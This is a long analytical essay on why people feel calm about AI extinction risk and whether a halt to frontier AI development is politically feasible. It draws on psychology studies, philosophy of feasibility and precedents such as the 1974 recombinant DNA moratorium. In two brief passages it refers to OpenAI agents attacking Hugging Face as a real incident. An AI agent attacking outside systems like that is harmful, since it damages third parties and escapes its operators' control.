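The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed the theory that people think about distant events more abstractly. In their theory, an event can be distant in four ways: it may be far in the future, take place far away, happen to other people or be unlikely to happen. Extinction from AI would happen everywhere and to everyone, but it is hypothetical, and many people place it far in the future.

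The danger may also seem further off than it is. People tend to underestimate growth that compounds, and Trippenbach and colleagues argue that this makes forecasts of rapid AI progress feel unrealistic. Suppose some measure of AI capability doubles every four months. After three years it will be 512 times as high, but someone who expects it to rise every four months by the amount it gained in the first four will predict only a tenfold increase. Trippenbach and colleagues did not test whether people make this mistake about AI, or whether correcting it makes the danger feel closer.

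Recent experiments on how distant a risk feels have studied risks other than extinction from AI. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes two, one about science funding and the other about the security of satellites against hackers. Both had three groups, and the researchers aimed to recruit 300 people for each group. One group used an AI tool that generated personalised "what if" stories, another read an expert's account, and the third used the tool for something unrelated, such as imagining a meeting with a celebrity. The personalised stories made the risks feel closer.

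A danger can feel more personal without changing what people are willing to do. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual report on climate change or an AI-generated letter from the future, written as if by an unnamed person or by the parent's own child. Both kinds of letter made parents more concerned for future generations than the report did, but neither detectably changed their support for climate policies or their donations to an environmental charity. If people respond to warnings about AI in the same way, making extinction feel closer might do little to increase support for a halt. But climate change was already a familiar political issue, and people's views on AI policy may be less settled.

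### Fiction and failed prophecies

Most people first encountered the idea of a hostile AI in a film. PauseAI argues that fiction has taught them to expect a happy ending, in which the machine makes a foolish mistake and the hero outwits it. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that films such as *The Terminator* lead audiences to associate an AI takeover with superhero villains rather than policy. Neither tested these claims on audiences. *The Day After* shows that fiction can also make a danger feel more real, and without films many people would have no picture of an AI catastrophe.

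Specialists, too, have the impression that fiction shapes the debate about AI. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* reports interviews from 2022 in which experts said that the most common stories about AI came from science fiction and Hollywood, not from the state of the technology. Some thought that stories about superintelligence were important but might distract people from more pressing problems.

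PauseAI's other explanation is that people have heard many failed predictions of the end of the world and think the warnings about AI are another one. Some critics do compare the two. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 article on press coverage of the subject, cites a Washington Post piece in which critics said that claims about extinction from AI "sound closer to a religion than research". These critics may already have doubted the claims for other reasons and used the comparison to express that doubt.

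The failure of every past prediction of human extinction is weaker evidence against the risk from AI than it looks, because a correct prediction would have left nobody to check it. People can reasonably distrust a group that has repeatedly named a date and been wrong. But to extend that distrust to AI researchers, they would need to show that the researchers reason in a similar way or have a similar record.

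### What warnings about AI do

If people are calm because nobody has made the danger clear to them, warnings should increase their concern. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third. These effects are modest, and the experiments did not test how long they lasted.

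Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, and they found no consistent evidence that it does. Participants in every group thought immediate harms such as misinformation and job losses were more likely than an existential catastrophe. They also rated its impact, if it occurred, about the same as that of the immediate harms. This looks like insensitivity to the size of a disaster, although a ten-point scale leaves little room to show that one disaster is thousands of times worse than another. The second experiment also measured support for AI policies, but the main article includes no result for it.

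A longer encounter seems to move newcomers more. In March 2026 Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, hosted a talk by Nate Soares of MIRI and questioned him on stage for about 35 minutes, partly with objections he had collected from colleagues. They surveyed the audience before and after (Kestin and Soares 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). Respondents estimated the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before the event raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

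This audience had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and was already unusually worried. There was no control group, and some people may have felt they should agree with the speaker they had just heard. The share who thought preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority started at 93%, so it could hardly rise, and it ended at 96%. The survey did not ask about a halt.

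Trippenbach and colleagues, most of whom work for organisations that campaign on AI or other causes, asked which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a politician. They showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time, drawn from a set of 18 on six themes, and asked them to pick the most and the least compelling. Each person did this 15 times. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death and struggle to care about dangers that have no link to their own lives. But the test only ranked messages against each other. People might find a warning about extinction less compelling than one about their children's safety and still find it alarming.

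The order in which people hear about different dangers may matter too. For *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the consultancy Engagious held focus groups that July and August with conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to record their reactions as they listened. Engagious recommends that campaigners begin with familiar problems such as jobs and harm to children, move on to the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, and only then raise catastrophe. This order gives people a real example before asking them to imagine a worse one. But focus groups like these can't show whether the same messages would have worked as well in another order.

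### How people keep a known danger at a distance

The experiments tested people one at a time, but people also learn from each other which dangers to talk about. The sociologist Kari Norgaard studied this in a rural Norwegian community during the unusually warm winter of 2000–2001. The snow came late, the ski slope relied on artificial snow, and the ice on the lake was too thin for fishing. In *Living in Denial* (2011), she reports that residents knew about climate change and connected it with the weather, yet it played little part in local politics or everyday life.

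Norgaard thinks climate change made residents feel afraid, helpless and guilty, partly because Norway's wealth came from oil. To control those feelings, they followed unspoken rules about what to discuss and where. They might joke about the weather, for example, then change the subject. On this account, someone can worry in private and still help maintain a silence that makes the danger seem unreal to everyone else. But Norgaard studied only one community, and its residents may also have kept quiet because they thought a small town could do little about the climate.

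Similar pressures may apply to AI. PauseAI says people fear ridicule if they mention extinction, and quotes the AI researcher Jeff Clune as saying it was once "almost dangerous from a career perspective to admit you were worried". If worried people stay quiet, others may wrongly conclude that hardly anyone shares their fear, a mistake that psychologists call pluralistic ignorance.

Helplessness may be another reason extinction from AI does not feel real. Joep Meindertsma, who founded PauseAI, thinks people find it hard to take in a danger they can do nothing about. In the surveys by Coleman and colleagues, 92% of one American sample thought humanity could at least slightly reduce the risk of extinction. Another sample rated governments as much more able to do so than ordinary citizens. So people can believe that humanity could reduce the risk and still feel unable to do much about it themselves.

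The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton described a more extreme lack of feeling in survivors of the atomic bomb in Hiroshima, whom he interviewed in 1962. Many recalled that they had soon stopped feeling anything, although they knew people were dying all around them. He called this psychic numbing, and saw it as a defence against an experience too terrible to bear. He later argued that a milder form allowed Americans to live ordinary lives under the threat of nuclear war, and weapons planners to discuss mass death in bland technical language.

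But the people Lifton interviewed had seen a catastrophe, while those who worry about AI have only read or thought about one. Psychic numbing suppresses a feeling, so it best explains why people who were once frightened later became calm. People who were never frightened by the idea must be calm for another reason, such as the missing alief that Gendler's theory would suggest.

Meindertsma says he was in that position himself for years. He discussed it in a conversation, published online, with Igor Ivanov, a psychotherapist who has clients in AI safety. Meindertsma had thought about AI safety for seven years but became frightened only fairly recently, after he saw GPT-4 and pictured how things could go wrong in his own life. He then cried often for about two months. He suspects that AI safety attracts people who are good at compartmentalizing. Being able to think about extinction without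 distress helps them conclude that the risk is serious, but it also keeps them from feeling it.

If Meindertsma is right, the people who know most about the danger may be unusually slow to demand a halt. But his evidence is his own experience and impressions rather than data. Ivanov, though, says that most of his clients from AI safety are anxious about existential risk, and that his own anxiety is part of what drew him to the work. People who see a therapist are not a typical sample, but they show that the field attracts anxious people as well as calm ones.

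People who build AI have a further reason not to dwell on the danger, which is that their own work may contribute to it. Yoshua Bengio, one of the field's pioneers, took the risk seriously only after many years. In an interview that PauseAI quotes, he said it was hard to accept that "the thing you've been working on for decades might actually be very dangerous". He thought he had not wanted to think about it much, and that others probably hadn't either.

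### Why the errors might run the other way

Most of the explanations so far suggest that people fear AI too little, but research on dread gives reasons to expect more fear. Slovic and his colleagues found that people fear hazards most when they seem uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and fatal, and that unfamiliar hazards also tend to worry them. In one study, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. The League members ranked medical X-rays, which are familiar and useful, 22nd, while the experts ranked them seventh.

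Experts and the public were partly judging different things. The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths in a typical year, while the public gave more weight to the chance of a disaster. But if dread can make people overrate the risk of nuclear power, it could also make them overrate the risk of extinction from AI, which would be uncontrollable, catastrophic and unprecedented. The AI most people use is familiar and useful, more like X-rays than nuclear power, which may be why many of them feel little dread about it.

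Availability can push people's estimates up as well as down. Dramatic deaths are easy to remember, so people tend to overestimate how often they happen. A film about killer robots might make an AI catastrophe seem likelier than it is, or too silly to consider.

Psychology can therefore explain why a person is calm or frightened, but it cannot show whether she is right. To find out, she would need evidence about AI itself, such as how well developers can control their systems and how quickly those systems are improving. Meindertsma and Ivanov, who are convinced that the danger is real, concede that people who worry about AI have their own delusions and unhealthy ways of coping, and that two sceptics who set out to discuss them would probably find plenty of material.

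## Why stopping AI seems impossible

A person can fear AI and still be unable to imagine anyone stopping its development. For example, *We're not ready*, an essay about pauses and company safety policies, gave more than a 10% chance that AI would transform the world within a few years, and said that if it did, adequate protections would not be ready in time. The essay said, "If it were all up to me, the world would pause now," but the decision was not the author's. Making the author more afraid would achieve little, because the obstacle is a belief about what other people will do.

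The belief that stopping AI is impossible could be accurate, but people can also hold it for reasons that have little to do with the real obstacles. If enough people hold it, nobody will try to stop AI.

### Reasons for dismissing a slowdown

The researcher Katja Grace noticed that people who worried about extinction from AI rarely discussed slowing it down. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she caricatured them as having spent fifteen years trying to design a godlike, perfectly good AI while thinking it delusional to ask many people to hold back. She wanted them to be as ambitious about slowing AI down as they were about designing a good one. By slowing down, she meant anything from cutting funds to halting whole categories of research until researchers could be confident the work was safe. She favoured this only tentatively, and mainly argued that it deserved some thought.

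Over months of conversations she had collected reasons for dismissing the idea, and she answered most of them.

| Reason for dismissing a slowdown | Grace's reply |
|---|---|
| Less careful rivals would win the race | Winning is worth little if the prize is likely to kill the winner |
| The whole world would have to sign an agreement | Shared interests, stigma and similar local laws can also coordinate people |
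| Nobody could convince enough people | Strangers are often worried already, and a few lab leaders might be enough |
| A delay of a year or two is futile | Each year gives eight billion people time to improve the situation |
| Regulators don't understand AI | Clumsy rules slow things down too |
| It would betray friends at AI companies | Those friends don't want to destroy the world either |

Grace guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI labs would bring a decent slowdown, but five months later the heads of three leading labs signed the statement on extinction and their companies carried on developing AI. Her reply about clumsy rules is also weaker than it looks. Such rules might slow AI, but a halt has to stop the dangerous work in particular.

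Her point about coordination is stronger, but it depends on how dangerous potential builders think AI is. Nobody needs a treaty to stop people from eating sand, because hardly anyone wants to. Similarly, if everyone who could build a dangerous AI thought it would probably kill them, good information alone might be enough to stop them, but few of them are that pessimistic.

Grace also suspected motives that people were less ready to defend. Some hoped that AI would arrive in time to extend their own lives. Others disliked conflict, or associated "slow down AI" with sabotage and terrorism. She noticed a habit of treating any nonzero force as unlimited, so that a delay that could not last forever counted as no delay. She compared the general attitude to that of a friend who is invited to the beach and objects that a package is due, then that it's windy, then that a jacket needs washing. If the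 friend raises a new problem each time someone solves the last one, the friend probably doesn't want to go.

Slowing AI down became a much more common goal among safety researchers around the time Grace's essay appeared. It is hard to know how much the essay contributed, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT three weeks earlier.

### Whether one pause would make the next one easier

By 2026 many people in the field had moved from saying "never" to a pause to saying "not yet". They wanted to pause at the last possible moment, so that researchers could use the most advanced AI to study safety. They also thought the public would tolerate only so much pausing, and might turn against AI safety if a pause came before any obvious danger.

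Grace answered them that summer with a short case for pausing as soon as possible. She doubted that anyone could stop AI at a chosen moment, because a halt takes time to arrange and development continues in the meantime. She also argued that a major obstacle to support for a pause is the sense that it is impossible. One pause would show that it is possible and leave in place the means to arrange another. In her view, the public largely dislikes AI but feels powerless because people have accepted that technological progress can't be stopped. If they saw institutions change its course, they would demand more. Michael Dickens (2026) added in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* that waiting until AI matches humans would make a pause harder to achieve.

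The best objection from Grace's readers concerned Covid. Before 2020 most people presumably agreed that a pandemic could require strict measures. After living through some, many judged them harshly, and opponents had time to organise. Doing something once makes it easier to repeat only if people think afterwards that it worked and was worth it. Another reader replied that lockdowns disrupted everyone's life, while a pause in AI research would barely affect most people. That is a fair answer for a short pause on training new models, but it is less convincing for a long one, which could hurt pensions and whole industries that had counted on better AI.

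Another reader thought an early pause was about as likely to hurt the chances of a later one as to help them. If only one country paused and a rival caught up, or if critics could show that the pause had reduced little immediate risk, the next proposal would have a worse reputation. Someone else shared Barnett's fear of a pause that never ends, because an agency that exists to prevent accidents has no reason to permit the technology again. They thought this had happened to nuclear power.

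Readers also disagreed about how long a pause would take to arrange. One pointed out that the US government had just restricted Anthropic's newest models, and could presumably order the large American labs to stop developing new ones almost as quickly. Others replied that restricting a model's release does not stop a company from building the next one, and that an international agreement could take years to negotiate and longer to come into force. Both sides could be right, since a domestic order could come much sooner than a verified agreement with rivals. But if the government could stop American labs within weeks, a halt is at least possible, though it is unclear whether it would last.

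### The belief that whatever can be built will be built

Technological determinism here means the belief that if a technology is possible, someone will build it whatever anyone decides. People outside engineering hold this belief too. Grace cites a nationally representative British survey in which people felt they had no control over the development of AI. Some blamed the power of companies or governments, and others gave some version of determinism as the reason.

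Nick Bostrom gave a careful version of the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), which Grace quotes. He conjectured that humanity will eventually obtain all important basic capabilities that technology could provide, if scientific and technological efforts "do not effectively cease". The condition matters because a halt is an attempt to make some of those efforts cease. The conjecture also sets no date. Even if superintelligence is certain to arrive within 500 years, governments might still delay it by 20 years, which would matter to the people alive during that time.

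To rule out a halt, a determinist needs the stronger claim that economic and military forces will quickly overcome any restraint. Grace thinks those forces are weaker than people assume. She lists valuable technologies that countries have held back out of caution, such as human cloning. She also cites the slow development of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mold on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans a year around 1930. The delay shows that a large potential benefit doesn't guarantee rapid development, but it is weaker evidence about AI, which already attracts enormous investment and thousands of researchers.

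Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, gave a more specific reason for pessimism in 2022. Because chips were everywhere and algorithms kept improving, he expected that two years after one group could build an AI able to destroy the world, five more could do it. He thought restraint by the leading groups would only delay the disaster unless both hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. This argument is about what a halt must cover, and it is consistent with supporting a halt to frontier AI, as Yudkowsky now does.

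### Making peace with what seems bound to happen

People may start to like an unwelcome outcome better because it seems likely. Psychologists call this "sweet lemons", the opposite of what the fox does in Aesop's fable when he decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour.

Either one is hard to detect in ordinary surveys. Before the 1980 US election, people tended to favour the candidate they expected to win, whether Ronald Reagan or Jimmy Carter, but they may have expected him to win because they favoured him. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, therefore changed people's expectations and measured what happened to their preferences. In the week before the 2000 election, they gave a short survey to 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University. Each form began with one of five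 forecasts, supposedly by experts, ranging from a 51–43 win for Al Gore to a 51–43 win for George W. Bush. People then rated on a nine-point scale how desirable each man's presidency would be.

Republicans and Democrats both tended to rate a candidate as more desirable the more likely he seemed to win, even when he belonged to the other party. The trend was clear in three of the four combinations of party and candidate, but the increase in Democrats' ratings of Bush was too small to rule out chance. People who supported neither party showed no such trend.

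In a second experiment, 203 Stanford students read that their tuition had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of changing over the next three years. Some read about an increase and others about a cut, and the change was either small or very large. The students objected less to a very large increase when it was more likely, and found a very large cut less attractive when it was less likely. The odds didn't affect how they rated small changes, so people seem to adjust their views this way only when they have something at stake.

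People who work on AI have a great deal at stake. If they think superintelligence is inevitable, they may come to see more good in it, and a halt that seems unachievable may begin to seem unwise too. Amodei rejects a halt on both grounds, and someone could move from the first to the second without noticing. But he gives separate reasons for the second, and experiments on groups cannot show how one person reached his views. The adjustment is also limited, since party loyalty still affected the ratings in the election study far more than the forecasts did.

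A halt can also come to seem likely. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* says that a pause or slowdown "seems pretty likely" after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Its author, who had advocated a pause, had also become more wary of one after discussing it with a researcher.

Kristin Laurin, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, reports three field studies of what happens when an expected change takes effect in *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018). Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable* gives their numerical results.

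- San Francisco banned the sale of plastic water bottles. Laurin surveyed 29 residents just before the ban began and 50 the following week. The second group liked it better.
- Ontario banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. She surveyed 127 smokers two days before the ban took effect and another 121 two days after. Those she reached afterwards played down how much they used to smoke in the places it covered.
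- Donald Trump became president in January 2017. She surveyed 621 Americans twice before his inauguration and once in the three days after it. They were nearly twice as likely to have become more positive about him as more negative. The shift appeared even among those who disapproved of how he had performed at the inauguration.

*People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, from the Association for Psychological Science, quotes Laurin's conclusion that polls about a planned policy overstate how much opposition will remain once it begins. If so, a halt might be more popular a week after it started than a week before, which would support Grace's view that one pause makes the next easier. But Laurin measured changes over days, and the first study was very small. The Covid measures suggest that acceptance can fade when a policy stays burdensome for months. People also get used to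 each new AI system once it is part of their lives, so the same tendency favours AI too.

### Misjudging what other people think

Pluralistic ignorance can also make a halt seem impossible, if people who would accept one wrongly think that nearly everyone else objects.

The classic study, published by Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller in 1993, surveyed Princeton University students about drinking. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) reconstructs three of its surveys, with 468 students in all. The students rated how comfortable they and the average student were with drinking on campus. On the whole, they thought the average student was more comfortable than they were. They were estimating their own average, so they could not all be right. One of the surveys asked 94 students about a campus ban on beer kegs. Those who wrongly thought their opinion differed from other students' were less inclined to act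 on it and felt more alienated from the university.

Climate policy is a closer comparison to AI. Gregg Sparkman, Nathan Geiger and Elke Weber reported in 2022 that Americans greatly underestimate how many of their fellow citizens support major climate policies. A politician who made the same mistake would overestimate how much voters would punish them for supporting such a policy.

The evidence about AI is still anecdotal. Campaigners for a moratorium complain that many investors, politicians and safety researchers would like AI progress to stop, but publicly back only milder measures because they fear seeming extreme. This may be a sensible choice for each of them, but it means everyone else hears only the milder proposals.

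To measure the error properly, researchers would ask people whether they support a halt and what share of others they think do. If 50% support a halt but the average guess is 25%, people underestimate its support. Surveys of legislators and AI company staff would be especially useful, because their guesses about their colleagues matter more than the public's guesses about each other. Finding such a gap would not prove that a halt is achievable, and a voter who knows exactly how popular a halt is might still expect companies to block it.

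### How a belief in impossibility can come true

Suppose ten legislators are considering a halt, and each will back it only if enough of the others already do. Two of them each need one other supporter. The remaining eight need two, three, four and so on up to nine, respectively.

If none of the ten legislators supports the halt, none of them starts to support it, and each correctly predicts that it will get no votes. All ten would tell a journalist that they didn't support it, and the journalist would report that it had no chance of passing.

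Now suppose one of the two legislators who need a single ally speaks first. The other joins her, which gives the legislator who needs two allies enough support to join as well. The process continues until the one who needs nine has joined and all ten support the halt. Nobody's opinion of AI has changed, and even the first legislator now has the ally she wanted. If everyone had expected ten votes from the start, that prediction would have been correct too.

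This process can stop early if the legislator who needed two allies needs three instead. It then ends with two supporters, and the first speaker looks foolish, although from outside this legislature would have looked the same as the one where the process continued. A third early supporter would restart it, but she may not realise that.

In this example, pessimism would be justified if five of the ten legislators opposed a halt whatever the others did, because it could then never get more than five votes. Asking legislators "Would you support a halt if most of your colleagues did?" would help show whether a legislature is opposed or its members are waiting for each other.

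Companies sometimes volunteer the conditions under which they would pause. A protest organiser who commented on Grace's case for a pause noted that Anthropic had said it expected to slow down or pause temporarily if other labs verifiably did the same. If several companies set similar conditions, they could all keep racing while each truthfully said it would rather stop.

### Why people who fear AI build it

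Elon Musk once warned that AI was far more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He later founded an AI company, and said in June 2025 that AI development was happening whether or not he took part, so he would "rather be a participant" than a spectator. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how an OpenAI researcher might reason in the same way. She might think that OpenAI will probably build the dangerous system without her if she leaves, and that Google will build it if OpenAI closes, so staying changes little and earns her a very large salary.

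"Someone else will do it" is a weaker excuse than it sounds, even for one engineer. If her resignation lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million, it would save 8,200 lives on average in a world of 8.2 billion people. The excuse holds only if her leaving would have practically no effect, or would make matters worse because her replacement would be less careful. Many people at the companies believe their leaving would make matters worse, and some of them may be right.

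It also cannot explain why someone would oppose a halt that covered everyone. A person who builds AI only because others would build it anyway should welcome a rule that stopped the others. *Making Sense of the Death Race* similarly points out that researchers now say China will build superintelligence if they don't, but OpenAI's founders did not give this reason when they started it. Anyone who thought it would be terrible for either side to build superintelligence would at least suggest a treaty. Amodei has since called for global cooperation on the pace of development, so this criticism does not apply equally to every builder.

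The same essay treats the "someone else" argument as only part of the explanation. It gives more weight to optimism, a professional culture that has got used to enormous risks, and beliefs that people state but do not feel. Those causes could keep a company building AI even if every rival stopped.

Researchers who have no company to defend may avoid the subject for more personal reasons. One of Grace's readers suggested that most people in AI safety love AI and look forward to the next generation of it, while campaigning is hard work that they are not good at and would not enjoy. This is plausible, and it fits Grace's observation that many people find it fascinating to work out how to create a mind. But it is one reader's impression of colleagues, and opponents of AI have motives too. A dislike of campaigning can explain why someone has not examined the case for a halt, but it is not evidence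 for or against that case.

### Whether the pessimists are right

The strongest reason to think a halt is impossible is that people can profit from building AI even if they accept the danger. An executive who puts the risk of disaster at 10% sees a 90% chance of wealth and influence. She shares the danger with everyone else on Earth, while much of the reward goes to her and her investors, so she may still have an incentive to continue even if she fully understands the risk. Grace compares a technology that will probably destroy the world to a useless gadget that nobody has any reason to make. That comparison works if disaster is nearly certain, but not if the executive believes the risk is 10%.

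*What if we just didn't build AGI*, an essay in favour of restraint, acknowledges many of the obstacles. Investors are spending hundreds of billions of dollars, companies expect markets worth trillions, and armies fear that an enemy will build advanced AI first. These incentives may be much stronger than those behind the technologies that countries have given up, and compliance with an AI agreement would probably be harder to verify. Its author doubts that a pause on all frontier development is feasible yet, and would first seek agreement on the warning signs that should trigger one.

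But companies' incentives do not determine what governments will do. A government is responsible for far more of the people a disaster would kill than a company is, and it can forbid what companies find profitable. The argument that a halt is impossible therefore depends on whether companies can capture governments and whether governments fear each other more than they fear AI.

Researchers could ask legislators and company leaders in confidence whether they would support a halt once most of the others did. If they said yes, the obstacle would largely be their expectation that the others would not support one. If they said no, the pessimists would be right about them. A real offer would be a better test than a survey, because people readily make promises they don't expect to have to keep.

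How OpenAI's training pause and Anthropic's delay end would also be evidence of the strength of competition. If the companies resume because a competitor is catching up, before they have the safeguards they wanted, competition is as strong as the pessimists claim. If they wait despite losing ground, it is weaker than they claim, at least over a few months.

People who call a halt impossible could also write down now the smallest step toward a halt that they are sure will not happen by a given date. Anyone who would have ruled out the pauses of 2026 has reason to be less confident in their sense of what is possible. Supporters of a halt should write down the steps they expect, with dates, since many of them believed in 2023 that the labs might agree to stop for six months.

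## What makes a halt politically feasible, and what past halts show

A halt is politically feasible to the extent that the people with power over AI would succeed in adopting and keeping it if they tried. Whether they will try and whether they should are separate questions, but people who call a halt infeasible often confuse the three.

### What "infeasible" can mean

This way of thinking about feasibility comes from Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's philosophy article *Political Feasibility* (2012), which proposed two tests. Under the first, only a hard constraint, such as a contradiction or a law of nature, can rule an option out. Soft constraints, such as a lack of money, weak institutions or a hostile culture, make success less likely, but people can sometimes change them. Under the second, one outcome is more feasible than another if someone who tried to bring it about would be more likely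 to succeed. *Feasibility Four Ways* (Hamlin, 2017) explains that the test assumes the person tries because it would be odd to call an action infeasible just because somebody doesn't want to do it.

A halt is clearly feasible by the first test, because training a frontier model takes enormous effort and money, and no law of nature forces anyone to do it. The serious obstacles to a halt are all soft, so the useful question is how feasible it is.

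Whether a halt is feasible depends on who is attempting it and by when. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, gives the example of a vineyard whose grapes must be picked before they rot. A fruit-pickers' union could do it, but a single picker or a crowd of people with no way to coordinate could not. She also notes that she cannot speak Portuguese today but could enrol in a class, which makes speaking it feasible for her later. Similarly, an engineer at OpenAI cannot halt frontier AI, but her company can halt its own work, Congress could halt the work in America, and the United States and China together could halt most of it. An international agreement with inspectors may be infeasible this year and feasible in five years, but only if governments start training the inspectors soon.

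A legislator can sometimes easily do what campaigners would struggle to achieve. In *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, Silva (2019) compares volunteers who want better American healthcare with a senator who has a healthcare bill in front of her. The volunteers need years and a lot of money, while the senator only has to vote. She may lose her seat for it, but Silva treats that as a drawback of voting, not a limit on what she can do. A politician who calls a halt infeasible may mean only that supporting one would hurt her career.

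The philosopher David Wiens disagrees with parts of this account. In *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier* (2014), he argues that money, institutions and political will also have hard limits, even if nobody knows exactly where they are. Silva replies that such limits would only add to the hard constraints and leave plenty of soft ones. Wiens's other objection matters more for AI. If we assume that people try, we ignore whatever stops them from trying, and their reasons can be respectable. Well-meaning governments may not cooperate because the stakes are high and they have no assurance that others will. Wiens thinks this happened to international economic cooperation between the world wars.

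Two governments could each prefer a joint halt on AI but be afraid to go first. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith can partly account for this, because they treat other people's motives as soft constraints. If the United States is trying to bring about a joint halt, China's reluctance makes it less feasible. But if the two countries count as a single agent, their fear of each other no longer counts as a constraint, and a halt looks much easier than it is.

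It therefore helps to estimate separately how likely the relevant people are to try and how likely they are to succeed if they do. Suppose two forecasters each see a 5% chance of a lasting halt. One thinks governments have a 10% chance of trying and a 50% chance of succeeding if they try. The other is sure governments will try but gives them only a 5% chance of succeeding. Either might say that "a pause is infeasible", as Amodei does, but only the second thinks a serious attempt would probably fail. Campaigners could raise the first forecaster's estimate by winning over politicians, but to raise the second's they would need something that made a halt more durable, such as better inspections.

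Someone who calls a halt infeasible might also mean that it can't be combined with other things she wants. Hamlin notes that actions can each be feasible even when the combination is not. Matthew Barnett's fear of a police state, for example, is about whether a long pause is compatible with personal freedom.

### When a probable failure is worth risking

A halt might be worth attempting even if it would probably collapse. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of extinction is 10% if nobody attempts a halt, 2% if a halt holds, and 12% if governments adopt one and it collapses. The last figure is higher than the first because a collapse might leave a less careful developer in the lead.

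If *p* is the chance that the halt holds, the risk after an attempt is 2% × *p* + 12% × (1 − *p*), or 12% − 10% × *p*. That is less than 10% whenever *p* is above 20%. Attempting a halt with only a 25% chance of holding would therefore lower the risk from 10% to 9.5%, saving 41 million lives in expectation.

The break-even point depends heavily on how much harm a collapse would do. The table changes only that figure.

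| Risk if the halt collapses | Chance of holding needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 10.5% | 6% |
| 12% | 20% |
| 15% | 38% |
| 20% | 56% |

If a collapsed halt left the world slightly safer than no attempt, perhaps because researchers had used the extra time well, any chance of success would justify trying. Someone who values the benefits of AI will want better odds. If she thinks that attempting a halt would delay benefits worth as much to her as a one-percentage-point reduction in risk, whether or not the halt held, the chance of success she needs rises from 20% to 30%.

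These calculations leave out the chance that governments will adopt a halt. If they never do, the risk stays at 10%. Suppose a halt has a 30% chance of holding once adopted, so that adopting it would lower the risk by one percentage point. A campaign with a 5% chance of getting it adopted would then lower the risk by 0.05 points, saving 4.1 million lives in expectation. A low chance of adoption makes campaigning less valuable, which may be a good reason to spend one's time on something else. But it is a poor reason to oppose a halt, because it doesn't make a good policy harmful. A low chance of holding can make the policy harmful, so it can be a good reason to oppose a halt.

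### Five attempts to hold back a technology

Past attempts give some idea of which halts hold. The five in the table range from a pause of a few months to a permanent ban, and one of them never began.

| Case | What was to stop | Who decided | Cost | How anyone checked | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–1975 | The gene-splicing experiments that seemed most dangerous | Scientists in the field | Months of delayed research | No inspectors; scientists relied on professional duty | Yes, until safety rules replaced it |
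| Heritable human genome editing | Pregnancies from edited embryos | Scientific bodies and national governments | Possible ways to prevent inherited disease | Ethics committees and medical regulators | Mostly, with a known breach in 2018 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, in force from 1975 | Developing, making and stockpiling biological weapons | Governments | A weapon that the United States had already renounced | No inspections | Not in the Soviet Union |
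| US supersonic airliner, 1971 | Federal funding for the aircraft | Congress | 7,500 jobs | Congress controlled the budget | Yes, though rivals built their own |
| Nuclear freeze, early 1980s | Testing, production and deployment of US and Soviet nuclear weapons | Voters and the House were in favour; the Senate and the president were not | None, as it never began | The two sides never negotiated any checks | It never began |

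### Halts that scientists started

Recombinant DNA combines genes from different species. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg was working with a virus that causes tumours in animals. A colleague worried that its genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in laboratories and in the human gut, and Berg put his own experiments on hold. In July 1974 he and other leading scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to do the same. They asked for a halt to only some recombinant DNA research. According to Time's *Doomsday*, the appeal covered experiments with animal tumour viruses and those that made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

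Many scientists protested, but Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, says that everyone observed the moratorium. It lasted about seven months. In February 1975 scientists from around the world met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed that research should resume under strict guidelines. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules the following year (National Library of Medicine, *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*). The riskiest experiments needed airlocks and protective clothing, and some required bacteria so weakened that only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Congress passed no law, but the NIH funded most of the research and could withhold money from anyone who broke the rules. The NIH could relax the rules as evidence showed that the dangers were minimal.

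This moratorium is the best precedent for a pause that works and then ends. It was narrow, scientists knew what they were waiting for, and they had a reason to cooperate, since they wanted their research to go ahead under rules they had helped write. But few people had money at stake. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique during the moratorium, and Genentech, the first company to make a business of it, was not founded until 1976.

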